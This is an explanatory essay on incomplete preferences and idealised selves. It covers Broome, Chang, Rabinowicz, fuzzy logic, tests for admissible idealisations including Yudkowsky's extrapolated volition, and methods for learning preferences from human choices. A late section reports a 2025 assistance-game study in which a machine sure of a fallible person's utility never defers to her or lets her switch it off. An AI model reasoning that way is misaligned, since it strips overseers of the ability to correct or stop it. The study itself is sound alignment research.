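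Broome assumes that, in a choice between two options, choosing one is wrong exactly when the other is better. The city Ana would then object only to Tuesday's choice, the philosopher Ana only to Monday's, and the farm Ana to both. At least one choice was wrong on every idealisation, so it is determinately true that the agent made a mistake. But it is indeterminate whether Monday's choice was wrong, and likewise for Tuesday's. If it were false, rather than indeterminate, that either option in each pair was better, both choices would have been permissible, and Broome thinks it would be hard to explain what went wrong.

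### Chang's fourth relation

Ruth Chang thinks that nothing need have gone wrong, because one option can be better than another, worse, equally good or "on a par" with it. Options on a par are comparable, but they differ in kind in a way that the other three relations cannot capture. She supports this with a "chaining argument". A great poet is clearly better than a terrible novelist, so the two are comparable. If the novelist improves by small steps, no single step could make them incomparable. A good novelist must therefore be comparable with the poet, even when neither is better and they are not equally good. Piggins and Salles reply that if "comparable" is vague, this is like arguing that one more grain of sand never makes a heap. Chang denies that "comparable" is vague here, but they note that she admits the argument for this is not decisive.

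In Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Chang gives two further arguments against vagueness. One is that an arbitrary stipulation can resolve a vague case but not a hard choice. If the actor Jason Statham is borderline bald, we can stipulate that he counts as bald, and no question remains. But if you are torn between investment banking and interior design, stipulating that banking is the better career leaves open how the two really compare. Robert Williams, who allows agents to resolve indeterminacy by a groundless judgement call, suggests that we feel uneasy afterwards because our peers might have decided differently. Chang answers that the question remains open even when nobody is uneasy. A teacher who doesn't much care about the answer might stipulate that one child's finger painting is more beautiful than another's, but that wouldn't settle whether it is.

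However, the contrast with ordinary vagueness is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. The speaker has adopted a new use of the word, and whether a given teenager is a child in the ordinary sense is as unsettled as before. Stipulating that the city Ana speaks for the real one similarly gives a definite answer but leaves the farm Ana's claim as good as it was.

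Chang's other argument concerns sequences of choices like the one above. She describes a person who turns down banking for interior design, and then gives up design for a banking job without the annual bonus. Broome's theory implies that this person made a mistake somewhere. Chang thinks the person may have been fully rational, because people can change direction when they face a hard choice, even at some loss. She thinks they can also create a new reason for an option by committing themselves to it. Broome doesn't think an earlier choice obliges anyone to stick with it. He allows that the student may later regret staying with his mother and leave, and says only that most of the mistake may then have been the earlier choice. He also replies that a person who has made all her commitments can still face a hard choice.

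Chang's case is stronger for people choosing for themselves than for agents acting on behalf of others. If Ana gives up the hospital and ends up with the money in the bank, she may have been finding out what she cares about. An agent who made the same choices for her would need a different justification.

Chang's view is also harder to derive from Ana's idealisations. Each of the three Anas prefers either the hospital or the wetland, so none regards them as on a par. If their preferences determine what is good for Ana, parity would have to come from the pattern of their disagreement.

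### Rabinowicz's permissible preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity by such a pattern. On his account, one option is better than another if everyone who considers them is rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. Piggins and Salles describe a version that represents these facts with a set of permissible preference orderings. An option is at least as good as another if it ranks at least as high on every ordering in the set. The orderings may leave some pairs of options unranked, and two options are incomparable if every ordering leaves that pair unranked. The account can therefore distinguish the hospital and the wetland, which are on a par, from the two hospital designs, which are incomparable.

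This account is attractive partly because it explains parity using only preference and permission, without Chang's additional basic relation. It also offers an explanation of the mistake in the sequence of choices. Someone who prefers the music school to the hospital, the bank to the music school and the hospital to the bank has circular preferences. Rabinowicz holds that this combination is impermissible, even if each preference is permissible on its own.

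Broome asks why circular preferences are impermissible. A common answer is that a series of trades can leave people who have them with something worse than they started with. But the account was supposed to explain that kind of outcome. Rabinowicz also suggests that to prefer x to y is to favour x more, which would mean that a person's preferences at any one time cannot be circular. Broome replies that someone could still change his mind between Monday and Tuesday, and that it is unclear why this would be forbidden.

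Rabinowicz's set of orderings could have the same members as Ana's representing set but support different conclusions. "Either the hospital or the wetland is better" is true on the supervaluation reading, because every idealised Ana prefers one to the other. It is false on Rabinowicz's reading, because neither preference is required. In a choice between the two, picking the hospital is clearly permissible for Rabinowicz, but for Broome it is indeterminate whether picking it is permissible, because the wetland may be better.

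Which reading is right depends on what an idealisation is for. If the three Anas are rival candidates for what Ana would want, supervaluation seems the natural choice. If each is a point of view the real Ana could reasonably adopt, rather than a description of a further fact, Rabinowicz's reading fits better. Both readings are compatible with the three having equally good claims to speak for her.

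### Degrees of preference

Another approach uses a fuzzy preference relation, which gives each comparison a degree of truth from 0 to 1. A simple way to set these degrees for Ana is to use the share of idealisations that support each claim. "The hospital is better than the wetland" would then be true to degree 2/3, and the reverse to degree 1/3.

Standard fuzzy logic gives "A and B" the lower of the degrees of A and B, and "A or B" the higher. In Ana's case, "the hospital is better than the wetland, and the wetland is better than the hospital" gets 1/3, although it is false on every idealisation. "One of the three projects is best" also gets 1/3, because each project is best on one idealisation, although the claim is true on all three. Fine objected in 1975 that no theory of this kind could handle the blob that is pink or red. Piggins and Salles answer that people who have already given up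 the principle that every sentence is true or false may not need to keep the rest of classical logic. Smith's *Undead argument* (2017) defends fuzzy theories against the claim that they conflict with how people ordinarily use such sentences, and says that others have already rebutted that claim several times. Even so, giving "one of the three projects is best" a value of 1/3 loses the information that all three idealisations agree on it.

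Broome's collapsing principle creates a further difficulty because, in a more general form, it implies that x is better than y whenever "x is better than y" is more true than the reverse. Since 2/3 is more than 1/3, the hospital would simply be better than the wetland. Any two unequal numbers would have this effect, so almost nothing would remain indeterminate. Piggins and Salles conclude that anyone who accepts the principle needs degrees of truth that cannot always be compared, an idea they trace to the mathematician Joseph Goguen.

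In Ana's case, the degree of a claim could be the set of idealisations on which it is true. One degree would be higher than another only if it contained every idealisation in the other and at least one more. The claim for the hospital would then have the degree {city, philosophy} and the claim for the wetland {farm}, and neither is higher. Combining the sets also gives the right results for "and" and "or". For example, "one of the three projects is best" gets all three idealisations. But this is supervaluation in different notation. Numerical degrees would add something new only if the idealisations had weights. If each idealisation simply counted equally, adding ten duplicates of the city childhood would raise the hospital's share from 2/3 to 12/13.

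### When "admissible" is vague

So far, Ana has had three admissible idealisations. Suppose there is a fourth candidate, in which she grew up in a commune that rejected modern medicine. This Ana agrees with the farm Ana about everything except the hospital, which she values at −1 and so ranks below the bank. If this idealisation is admissible, the hospital is no longer determinately better than the bank; otherwise, nothing changes.

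It may be a borderline case. The commune gave her a full childhood, but it may have kept her from learning things that an idealised person should know. In that case, the list of idealisations could acceptably have either three members or four. "The hospital is determinately better than the bank" is true on the shorter list and false on the longer one, so the sentence is itself indeterminate. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

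Fine extends supervaluation to such cases by adding levels. The first level contains individual ways of making a word precise, the second contains acceptable sets of those ways, the third contains acceptable sets of those sets, and so on. With one fixed set of acceptable ways, whatever is determinately true is also determinately determinately true, but this no longer follows when several sets are acceptable. For example, all three original Anas may agree about the hospital and the bank while it remains unclear whether their agreement is enough for determinate truth.

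Some philosophers deny that higher-order vagueness exists, noting that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Defenders reply that iterated phrases are confusing but meaningful, and that "borderline" leads to the same paradoxes as other vague words. "Admissible" appears to lead to them too. One day of moral philosophy would not give Ana's idealised self much authority, but many years might, and it is hard to believe that she acquires it on a particular day.

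A cautious agent could include every idealisation that might be admissible. Fine considers a similar policy, which treats anything that looks like a borderline case as a clear one. Including the commune would shrink Ana's shared core from six comparisons to five, because the hospital would no longer rank above the bank. Including only the clearly admissible idealisations would keep all six, but the agent would then ignore a version of Ana who may have as good a claim as the others. Neither policy removes the vagueness entirely, since "might be admissible" and "clearly admissible" also have borderline cases.

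## How the set of admissible idealisations is fixed

Admitting one doubtful childhood removed the ranking of the hospital above the bank from Ana's shared core. Anyone who relies on that core therefore needs a test for which idealisations belong in the set.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined the candidate tests in 2021, explains the difficulty by comparing people with an imaginary robot called Clippy, whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot for its goals. They could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check the slot to see that the goal had survived. But they wouldn't need to idealise Clippy to find out what it valued, because they could read that in the slot too. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, desires and habits of thought that idealisation has to turn into coherent values. The test therefore cannot be that an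 idealisation leaves the person's real values unchanged, because on this kind of theory the real values are whatever a proper idealisation produces. Yet the test must exclude some changes, since enough surgery on Ana's brain could make her want above all to eat bricks.

Someone also has to be able to apply the test. A comment on the essay by crazy88 and a co-author gives the example of telling a chess programmer that the program should make good moves, and that good moves are wise and highly informed ones. This doesn't help the programmer, who needs a rule for recognising a won position. Telling a theorist to admit the "best" idealisations is equally unhelpful.

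### Full information

The most familiar test is whether the idealised self has full information about the options, regardless of what the person thinks about idealisation. Sobel defends it by arguing that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the real option. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and the happy marriage she pictures is not one she can have. Full information would give her an accurate forecast of each option, including how it would feel. On this view, a theorist can choose between idealisations by how accurately each forecasts the options, without first deciding what the idealised person should conclude. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein had thought this impossible. Enoch, whose watch example prompted Sobel's defence, was not satisfied. His reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, starts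 from the fact that theories of this kind usually privilege some of a person's responses over others.

Carlsmith suggests a further reason for the test. A person with full information has nothing left to learn about the world, so no later discovery could show that they were wrong.

Both reasons work best for mistakes of fact. Carlsmith lists eight people whose desires seem to be in error, but thinks only one is making a straightforward factual mistake. This is Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Giovanni thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and he sees no moral difference between the two cases. More facts might change how Harriet and Giovanni feel, but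 the facts don't determine which of their conflicting attitudes they should give up.

Taken strictly, the test excludes all three of Ana's idealisations. The city Ana and the farm Ana each don't know what the other's childhood was like, and the philosopher Ana had neither childhood. A fully informed Ana would need to know all these lives first-hand, but living one childhood would change how she experienced the next. Similarly, in Sobel's example, someone who has kissed several people can no longer have a first kiss.

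### Rosati's doubt about a single adviser

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no single self could occupy all the relevant perspectives (her argument is explained in a review, Norlin 1995). Suppose someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others, and only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no stable personality on which to base a preference between them.

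Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Gerald Beaulieu's 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, also disputes her argument. According to gwern's survey in *Against utilitarianism*, Beaulieu holds that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate differing viewpoints. This might explain how an Ana with both childhoods could understand them, but not which outlook she would use to compare them.

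Rosati also argues that a person may have no reason to care what a fully informed adviser wants. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must empathise with them to understand the discomfort this causes, but the woman may lack empathy and not care what an empathetic adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would want it. Beaulieu answers a related objection of Rosati's by counting a person's ideals among her present motivations. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, her adviser's empathy is relevant to something she already cares about. If she has no such wish, the objection seems to stand.

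Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a weaker test that requires only that people know everything they are capable of knowing. A set of idealisations suits this test well, because the city Ana and the farm Ana could each learn whatever someone with her childhood can learn, and neither would have to combine the two outlooks. But the weaker test admits very many Anas, because almost any childhood or career would teach her something that the others could not.

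### Galaxy Joe and the egoist's novel

Carlsmith doubts that full information, even if one mind could hold it, would give that mind authority over the original person. Such a mind would need a memory and powers of thought vastly greater than any human's. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something for which the present Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe warily compares it to happiness and thinks it is probably not conscious. The present Joe could create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

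Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that made him. But he can't infer from this whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien. In principle, one could build an ant up into an equally vast mind, and few people would think that this mind's opinions determined what was good for the ant. If humans are different, full information alone doesn't explain why.

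One might answer that an idealised self should be judged by how it came about. In a note to their essay, crazy88 and their co-author distinguish an idealised agent, defined by traits such as unlimited knowledge, from an extrapolated agent, defined by a process that starts with the original person. A theorist who cares about the process then has to say which processes are sound. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too could regard it as brainwashing or as a way to discover a better view of life. After reading it he would take the second view, but we would expect that even if the novel had brainwashed him.

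One possible rule is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content. This would exclude an orator who could persuade people of anything, or a pattern of pixels with the same effect, but not the novel, which works because of its content. The rule would also count against ordinary attachments to a family or a home town, since most people would have become attached to a different family or town if they had grown up there. Both of Ana's imagined childhoods would then be suspect.

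Theorists often add other conditions, such as vivid imagination, empathy, or deciding in a calm hour. Carlsmith asks why a calm hour should count for more than a passionate one. The same difficulty affects reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Someone has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. A scientist can favour simplicity because simple theories have often turned out to be true, but here there is no independent truth to check the result against.

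### Asking the person

A theorist could let the person choose these conditions. Yudkowsky includes such a rule in coherent extrapolated volition, where people's wishes are to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Before extrapolating Fred's volition, the AI would ask which of his desires he wants it to include. Ana might trust a version of herself who had lived in more places, but not one who had reasoned her way out of caring about music. Her choice would then admit the city and farm Anas but exclude the philosopher Ana.

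But Ana may be as divided about idealisation as she is about the hospital and the wetland. On some days she might trust argument more than experience, and on others the reverse. A person's answers to such questions might also depend on the weather or on breakfast. Asking an idealised Ana to settle the matter would not help, because the actual Ana is undecided about which idealised Ana to ask. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure.

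Even if Ana had a settled view, it is unclear why her attitudes to idealisation should override her other attitudes. Harriet's wish not to be cruel and her wish to see her co-worker suffer are both desires. Most people would side with the first, but probably because cruelty is bad, not because a desire about another desire automatically has more authority.

The test also leaves no way to correct the person's present view of idealisation. Suppose Ana favours a method of reflection and then learns that it would make her indifferent to her family. She might reasonably reject the method instead of giving up her family. Other people might favour methods that fixed their beliefs early and left them permanently ignorant. We can't exclude those methods because these people would reject them if better informed, since that appeals to their idealised attitudes and the test relies on their actual ones.

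### Asking the idealised person

On one version of that appeal, an idealisation is admissible if the resulting self would endorse it. All of Ana's idealisations could easily pass this test. The city Ana may be glad that she grew up among concert halls, the farm Ana that she learned to love wetlands, and the philosopher Ana that she gave up some bad arguments. The Ana raised in the commune may be just as glad that nobody taught her to trust doctors.

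A brainwashed self can also pass the test of self-endorsement. If somebody made Ana care only about paperclips, she would have good reason to approve of the process, since it led her to the goal she now thought most important. Carlsmith concludes that self-endorsement is too easy to obtain. Requiring it may rule out idealisations that leave people appalled at what they have become, but it cannot distinguish insight from thorough brainwashing.

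Requiring the selves to endorse one another would be more demanding. The three Anas would presumably reject the paperclip enthusiast, so she would no longer qualify alongside them. But a group of paperclip enthusiasts could all endorse one another, as could a group of Anas raised in communes, and the requirement wouldn't determine which group represents Ana.

Alternatively, a separate panel could check each step of the process. Carlsmith considers ten copies of a person who think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for as long. He wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years or a further panel to check the checkers. His worry would remain even with unlimited computing power, because the outcome is supposed to determine what is right for the person. Any error that the last panel missed would become part of the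 standard, even though a further panel could always, in principle, have caught it.

Asking what definition of wisdom Fred would choose if he were wiser is circular, because the question already needs a definition. Yudkowsky avoids this by first asking what definition Fred would choose if he knew more and thought faster, then what definition that wiser Fred would choose, and so on until the answer stops changing. Each step uses a standard that an earlier Fred has supplied. Yudkowsky doesn't mind if there are several stable answers, as long as the resulting world is a good place to live. Each stable answer would be a candidate member for a theorist building a representing set.

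### How idealising multiplies selves

Idealisation can rule out options, as it ruled out milk for Lonnie, but the philosopher Alex Horne argued in 2022 that it also adds them. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit might love it after one bite, so on most theories of this kind, trying it would be good for them. Full information would reveal many such fruits and careers.

Horne applies this to a woman called Greenie, who wants health, happiness, interesting work and close relationships, and who cares very strongly about protecting the environment. She could pursue these aims as a conservationist in the Indian town of Rangat or as an investment banker in Brussels who finances green technology. She could also become an eco-terrorist, which might give her loyal comrades, the intellectual challenge of planning attacks and an overwhelming sense of purpose. Someone who believes in objective moral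 reasons can say that Greenie has reason not to kill people. Someone who bases Greenie's reasons on her idealised desires cannot say this if those desires are consistent and well informed.

Perhaps one ideal Greenie could understand all these lives and find them equally attractive, which would leave her no way to choose between them. If Rosati is right that no single self could understand them all, there are several ideal Greenies, and they may despise each other. The conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist's violence, and the terrorist would be disgusted by the conservationist's comfort and small contribution.

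An ideal Greenie need not keep all of her present desires either. The banker might ruin her health but have a richer life and do far more for the environment. If large gains elsewhere can compensate for losing something she values, many more combinations are possible.

Horne assumes without argument that Greenie could be happy as a terrorist. The example shows that consistency and full information would not exclude an idealised self who wants to blow up power stations, if someone's desires led that way. It doesn't show that typical people have such idealised selves, because many people who care about the environment also care about other people, and more information might strengthen that concern.

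### Can theoretical virtues break the tie?

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, the most elegant, or the one that requires the fewest changes to their existing beliefs. A theorist might choose among ideal selves in the same way. Horne replies that these virtues are either outside standards or part of what makes a self ideal. If they are outside standards, someone who thinks a person's good depends on her own desires has no right to impose them. If they are part of what makes a self ideal, every ideal self already has them, so they cannot help the theorist choose.

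The second half of this argument is incomplete if the virtues come in degrees, because one could then define the ideal self as the simplest or most elegant candidate, and that definition could pick out a single candidate. Horne recognises this but points out that one would still need a reason to expect it in most cases.

Conservatism, the preference for as little change as possible, looks the most promising because it ties the ideal self to the actual person, but it doesn't determine how to measure change. Suppose the present Ana ranks the hospital first, followed by the music school, the wetland, the bank and speculation. If we count pairwise comparisons, the city Ana is closest to her, agreeing on nine of ten, while the farm and philosopher Anas agree on eight each. If preserving her first choice matters most, the philosopher Ana is closest, because only she also ranks the hospital first.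 One could instead weight Ana's preferences by their strength or by how long she has held them.

Horne also thinks conservatism gives too much authority to the starting point. People idealise because their present desires may rest on ignorance and confusion, and the self that changes least may keep the most confusion. On Horne's view, every ideal self is equally the person's own, however different it looks. This is harder to accept for selves like galaxy Joe, who is connected to the present person by a long series of changes that the person could not follow.

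### Yudkowsky's "distance"

Yudkowsky takes account of such changes with a measure he calls "distance". It reflects how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person, and how firm the steps were that led to it. He describes three grades:

- Short distance: the person would readily agree once somebody explained the wish.
- Medium distance: the person would need extended education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious.
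- Long distance: the person would find the wish incomprehensible, and not merely outrageous or annoying.

Fred's wish for the box with the diamond is a short-distance extrapolation, and leaving his plan to kill Steve out of his volition is a medium-distance one. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should normally stay at short distance, because they are bad at extrapolating and too inclined to interfere in others' lives. He would let a sufficiently capable AI go further, but would give wishes less influence the more distant they are.

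As people's extrapolated selves grow more distant from their present ones, their recommendations lose force faster than their warnings do. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but not a good reason to fill their lives with cheesecake. He can imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want to understand the reason for doing so.

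Trust in an idealised self seems to fade gradually. Carlsmith describes a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost a great deal. But if it makes copies of itself, builds a civilisation and experiments with new kinds of mind, he becomes steadily less sure that its values have any authority over him, and there is no obvious stage at which they lose that authority.

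A limit on distance can exclude moral progress as well as corruption. Yudkowsky points out that even most abolitionists in America in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A test that required ready agreement would have excluded idealised versions of them who had overcome this prejudice. Allowing extended education and argument would probably admit those versions, but it might also admit versions whom a clever teacher had talked into worse views.

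The grades also conflate understanding with agreement. Ana can easily understand why someone who grew up on a farm would love a wetland, but perhaps no explanation would persuade her to put the wetland first. The farm Ana's wish is not at short distance, because the present Ana wouldn't readily agree with it. It is not at long distance either, because she understands it easily. It also doesn't seem to be something that more education would make obvious. Yudkowsky calls his measures ad hoc and expects better principles to replace them.

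Distance is also hard to combine with a representing set. If a distant Ana's objections should count for less than a nearby Ana's, the theorist must attach weights to the members of the set, but the unanimity ordering ignores weights. The alternative is a cut-off, which gives full blocking power to an Ana just inside it and none to an Ana just outside.

### Strict tests and loose tests

A theorist could exclude the eco-terrorist from Greenie's idealised selves by requiring those selves to respect other people's lives. Few would object to that value, but it would come from the theorist, and the purpose of idealising Greenie was to find out what she values. Requirements of empathy, calm or closeness to the present self raise the same problem in a milder form. People disagree about how much these things matter, and a theorist can't make the test strict enough to produce a small, harmonious set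 without taking a side.

A theorist who refuses to take sides can require only that idealised selves be consistent and informed. This admits the conservationist, the banker and the terrorist, as well as galaxy Joe and the convert to egoism. Selves this different might agree about almost nothing.

A theorist may be tempted to adjust the test until the resulting set looks reasonable. Yudkowsky discusses a similar temptation for the programmers of coherent extrapolated volition, who might try one definition after another until they liked the outcome. He would allow them about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and warns strongly against sixteen. Such a limit reduces a theorist's ability to steer towards a particular answer, but it doesn't make the chosen test neutral.

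Carlsmith doubts that a neutral test exists. He thinks deciding which idealised selves to trust is partly deciding who to be. Horne likewise leaves the choice to the actual person. An agent acting for Ana could ask her which selves she trusts, but her answer would be another of her present attitudes, and it might have been different if she had read a different book that week.

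## Learning a set of preferences from human choices

An agent acting for Ana can observe the actual Ana's choices and ask her questions, but it can't interview the Ana who grew up on a farm. Even the actual Ana's answers will usually fit many utility functions. Some methods keep all the functions that fit instead of picking one. The result resembles a representing set, but it contains multiple functions because the agent doesn't yet know which one is right.

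### Necessary and possible preferences

*Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) presents a method of this kind, robust ordinal regression, for ranking options on several criteria. A person compares a few options she knows well, and the method keeps every additive value function that reproduces her comparisons. Such a function scores an option on each criterion separately, never gives a lower score for a better performance, and adds up the scores. One option is necessarily preferred to another if all the remaining functions assign it at least as high a value, and possibly preferred if at least one does. The necessary ranking is therefore the unanimity ordering of the remaining functions.

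Suppose Ana is comparing plans that earn points for health and for nature, and that she values a plan at

u = w × health + (1 − w) × nature

for some weight w between 0 and 1. She prefers a plan with 3 points for health and 1 for nature, written (3, 1), to the plan (1, 2). The first is worth 1 + 2w and the second 2 − w, so w must be above 1/3. She also prefers (1, 3) to (3, 1). This means that 3 − 2w is greater than 1 + 2w, so w must be below 1/2. Every weight between 1/3 and 1/2 fits both answers.

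These weights also settle some comparisons that Ana has never made. The plan (4, 0) is worth 4w and the plan (1, 1) is worth 1. Since 4w is above 1 for every remaining weight, (4, 0) is necessarily preferred to (1, 1). The plan (0, 3) is worth 3 − 3w, which is less than 4w only if w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Some of the remaining weights are above 3/7 and others are below it, so (4, 0) and (0, 3) are each possibly preferred to the other.

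As Ana answers more questions, the necessary ranking gains pairs and the possible one loses them. She could next compare (4, 1) with (1, 3), which are equally good when w is 0.4. If she prefers (1, 3), her weight is below 0.4 and (0, 3) becomes necessarily preferred to (4, 0). If she prefers (4, 1), her weight is between 0.4 and 0.5, and either (0, 3) or (4, 0) could still be better.

A ranking is "necessary" only relative to the assumed form of the utility function. Suppose the first point for nature matters far more to Ana than later ones, so that she values 0, 1, 2 and 3 points for nature at 0, 5, 5.5 and 7.5, and each point for health at 1. This function fits both of her original answers, but it values (4, 0) at 4 and (1, 1) at 6. Greco and colleagues allow such functions, so their method would not rank (4, 0) above (1, 1) from those two answers. That ranking came partly from the assumption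 that every point for nature has the same weight.

### When answers conflict or run out

Suppose Ana adds that she prefers (0, 1) to (2, 0). With a single weight, this requires w to be below 1/3, which contradicts her first answer, so no function of that form remains. According to Greco and colleagues, such a conflict can arise because a person's preferences don't fit the assumed form, are unstable, or depend on a criterion that the model leaves out, or because the person made a mistake. In Ana's case, the assumed form could be the cause, because the function that puts a high value on the first point for nature fits all three answers.

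When a person's answers conflict, the method can find the smallest groups of answers whose removal would end the conflict, and the person decides which to withdraw. In an invented example, a chief executive hiring a sales manager ranks four candidates he has interviewed and then adds two he hasn't. When the software finds a conflict, he withdraws his judgment about one of those two. He can also sort his answers by confidence. His surest answers give a short necessary ranking, and adding the less certain ones extends it.

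Researchers still use the same basic approach. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) applies it to financial risk. Its method keeps a set of plausible functions for a decision maker, assesses risk by the worst case within that set, and uses further questions to narrow the set.

This works only while the person can answer. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) notes that a person may hesitate or be unable to decide, and that a questioner who keeps halving an interval may reach a point where they can't be more specific. If Ana can't choose between (4, 0) and (0, 3), the questioner can record that or press her to choose.

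### Representing a person with one number per outcome

To train a language model, AI developers commonly show people two answers to the same request and press them to choose the better one. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single number, and train the language model to produce answers with high numbers.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that a single number cannot represent incomplete preferences. Its example is a person who could stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may neither prefer one option nor consider them equally good. But a reward model, like any single utility function, can only represent a preference or a tie.

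Boltzmann rationality, a common model of human error, cannot represent a person who is torn between two options. It assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If someone picks each of two options half the time, the model implies that they either value the two equally or choose entirely at random.

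Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several alternatives. One is a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each kind of value. Another is an interval of utilities for each option, although intervals can fail to rank an option above a slightly worse version of itself, as with Ana's improved hospital. A list of all the person's comparisons would avoid both problems, but it would be enormous and give little guidance in new situations. They conclude that a practical replacement has to be compact.

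More flexible representations are also harder to learn. A utility function over whole histories can express the wish to keep a promise, which a standard reward function can't easily do because it adds up rewards for separate moments. But if a person buys ten apples and then two oranges, one such utility function might assign more utility to apples than to oranges, while another might assign utility only to that exact sequence of purchases. Both fit the evidence, so a learner who keeps every compatible function will have a larger set and fewer necessary preferences.

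### Why forced choices can look like mistakes

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study what a machine learns from a person who has to choose between incomparable options. They use an assistance game, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility without being told what that utility is. The person first sends the machine a set of her comparisons. The machine then has a proposal to replace the status quo. It can carry out the proposal, do nothing, or defer to her. If it defers, she either allows the proposal or switches the machine off and keeps the status quo.

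With a single utility function, the best action depends on how reliable the person is and how certain the machine is:

- If the person never makes mistakes and the machine is uncertain about her utility, deferring is always best.
- If she sometimes makes mistakes and the machine is certain, deferring is never best. The machine expects to choose correctly by itself, whereas she might overrule it by mistake.
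- If she sometimes makes mistakes and the machine is uncertain, either consideration may win.

A machine that is certain but wrong won't defer to a fallible person either. In 1,000 simulations with 30 error-prone comparisons each, a machine that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred.

Suppose the actual Ana has two utility functions, which happen to match those of the city Ana and the farm Ana. When she chooses, she weights the first by w and the second by 1 − w, but w varies slightly from day to day. The hospital scores 5 points higher than the wetland on the first function and 5 points lower on the second. If w is 0.52 on Monday and 0.48 on Tuesday, she picks the hospital on Monday and the wetland on Tuesday. She picks the hospital over the bank on both days, because it scores higher on both functions.

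Let d₁ and d₂ be how much more Ana values x than y on her two functions. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, if w has mean t and a small standard deviation τ, she chooses x with a probability of approximately

Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person with one utility function who makes random errors would follow a formula of the same form. The apparent errors are larger when d₁ and d₂ are further apart, as they tend to be when the two functions disagree about which option is better. To a learner who assumes a single function, Ana therefore looks unreliable, although she has made no mistake. A machine that felt sure of her utility would then have no reason to defer to her.

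The proof depends on how people choose when they are torn. If Ana always used the same weight, her forced choices would be consistent, and the learner would wrongly infer a complete set of preferences from what was only a habit. Benavoli and colleagues point to other models of choice in which forced decisions also vary, but how people actually choose is an empirical question.

Their remedy is to let people keep several options, and to learn a separate utility function for each consideration. In one simulation, the person had two hidden utility functions. She kept only the first of two options worth (9.47, 3.05) and (7.25, 1.79), but kept both when the second was worth (9.1, 8.88). After 100 such choices, the machine had recovered both functions, up to changes that preserve the order of the options. It was given the number of functions in advance, which a learner would not have with a real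 person.

If there are several utility functions and the person makes no mistakes, deferring is never dominated, meaning no other action is clearly better. Benavoli and colleagues treat this as recovering their earlier results. But the guarantee is weaker than in those results for an uncertain machine, because an action can be undominated without being best. If the proposal and the status quo are incomparable, no ranking requires the machine to defer.

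They also warn that someone with only one utility function may decline to choose because two options are too close in value to tell apart. An answer of "I can't say" therefore doesn't by itself show that a person has several utility functions.

### An experiment on forced choice

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested whether people make more consistent choices when they can decline to choose. They ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews, in 2013–14 and 2018, using five headsets with similar prices but different features. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could select "I'm not choosing now".

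At the end, each participant made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one participant in four won the headset they chose. Winners started with £7 in the first experiment and £8 in the second. They lost £1 or 50p if they had deferred at the selected menu, but £4 or £6 if they changed an earlier choice.

The analysis covered 282 people, 128 in the forced group and 154 in the other. The researchers excluded 92 others, including 58 who deferred even when a menu contained only one headset. The table shows the share of people whose choices never contradicted one another. "Decisive" and "indecisive" refer to the bottom and top thirds of scores on an indecisiveness questionnaire.

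| Participants | Forced to choose | Free to defer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 55% | 69% | 0.075 |
| Second experiment | 60% | 74% | 0.170 |
| Both experiments | 57% | 71% | 0.018 |
| Decisive people | 70% | 72% | 1.00 |
| Indecisive people | 47% | 78% | 0.003 |

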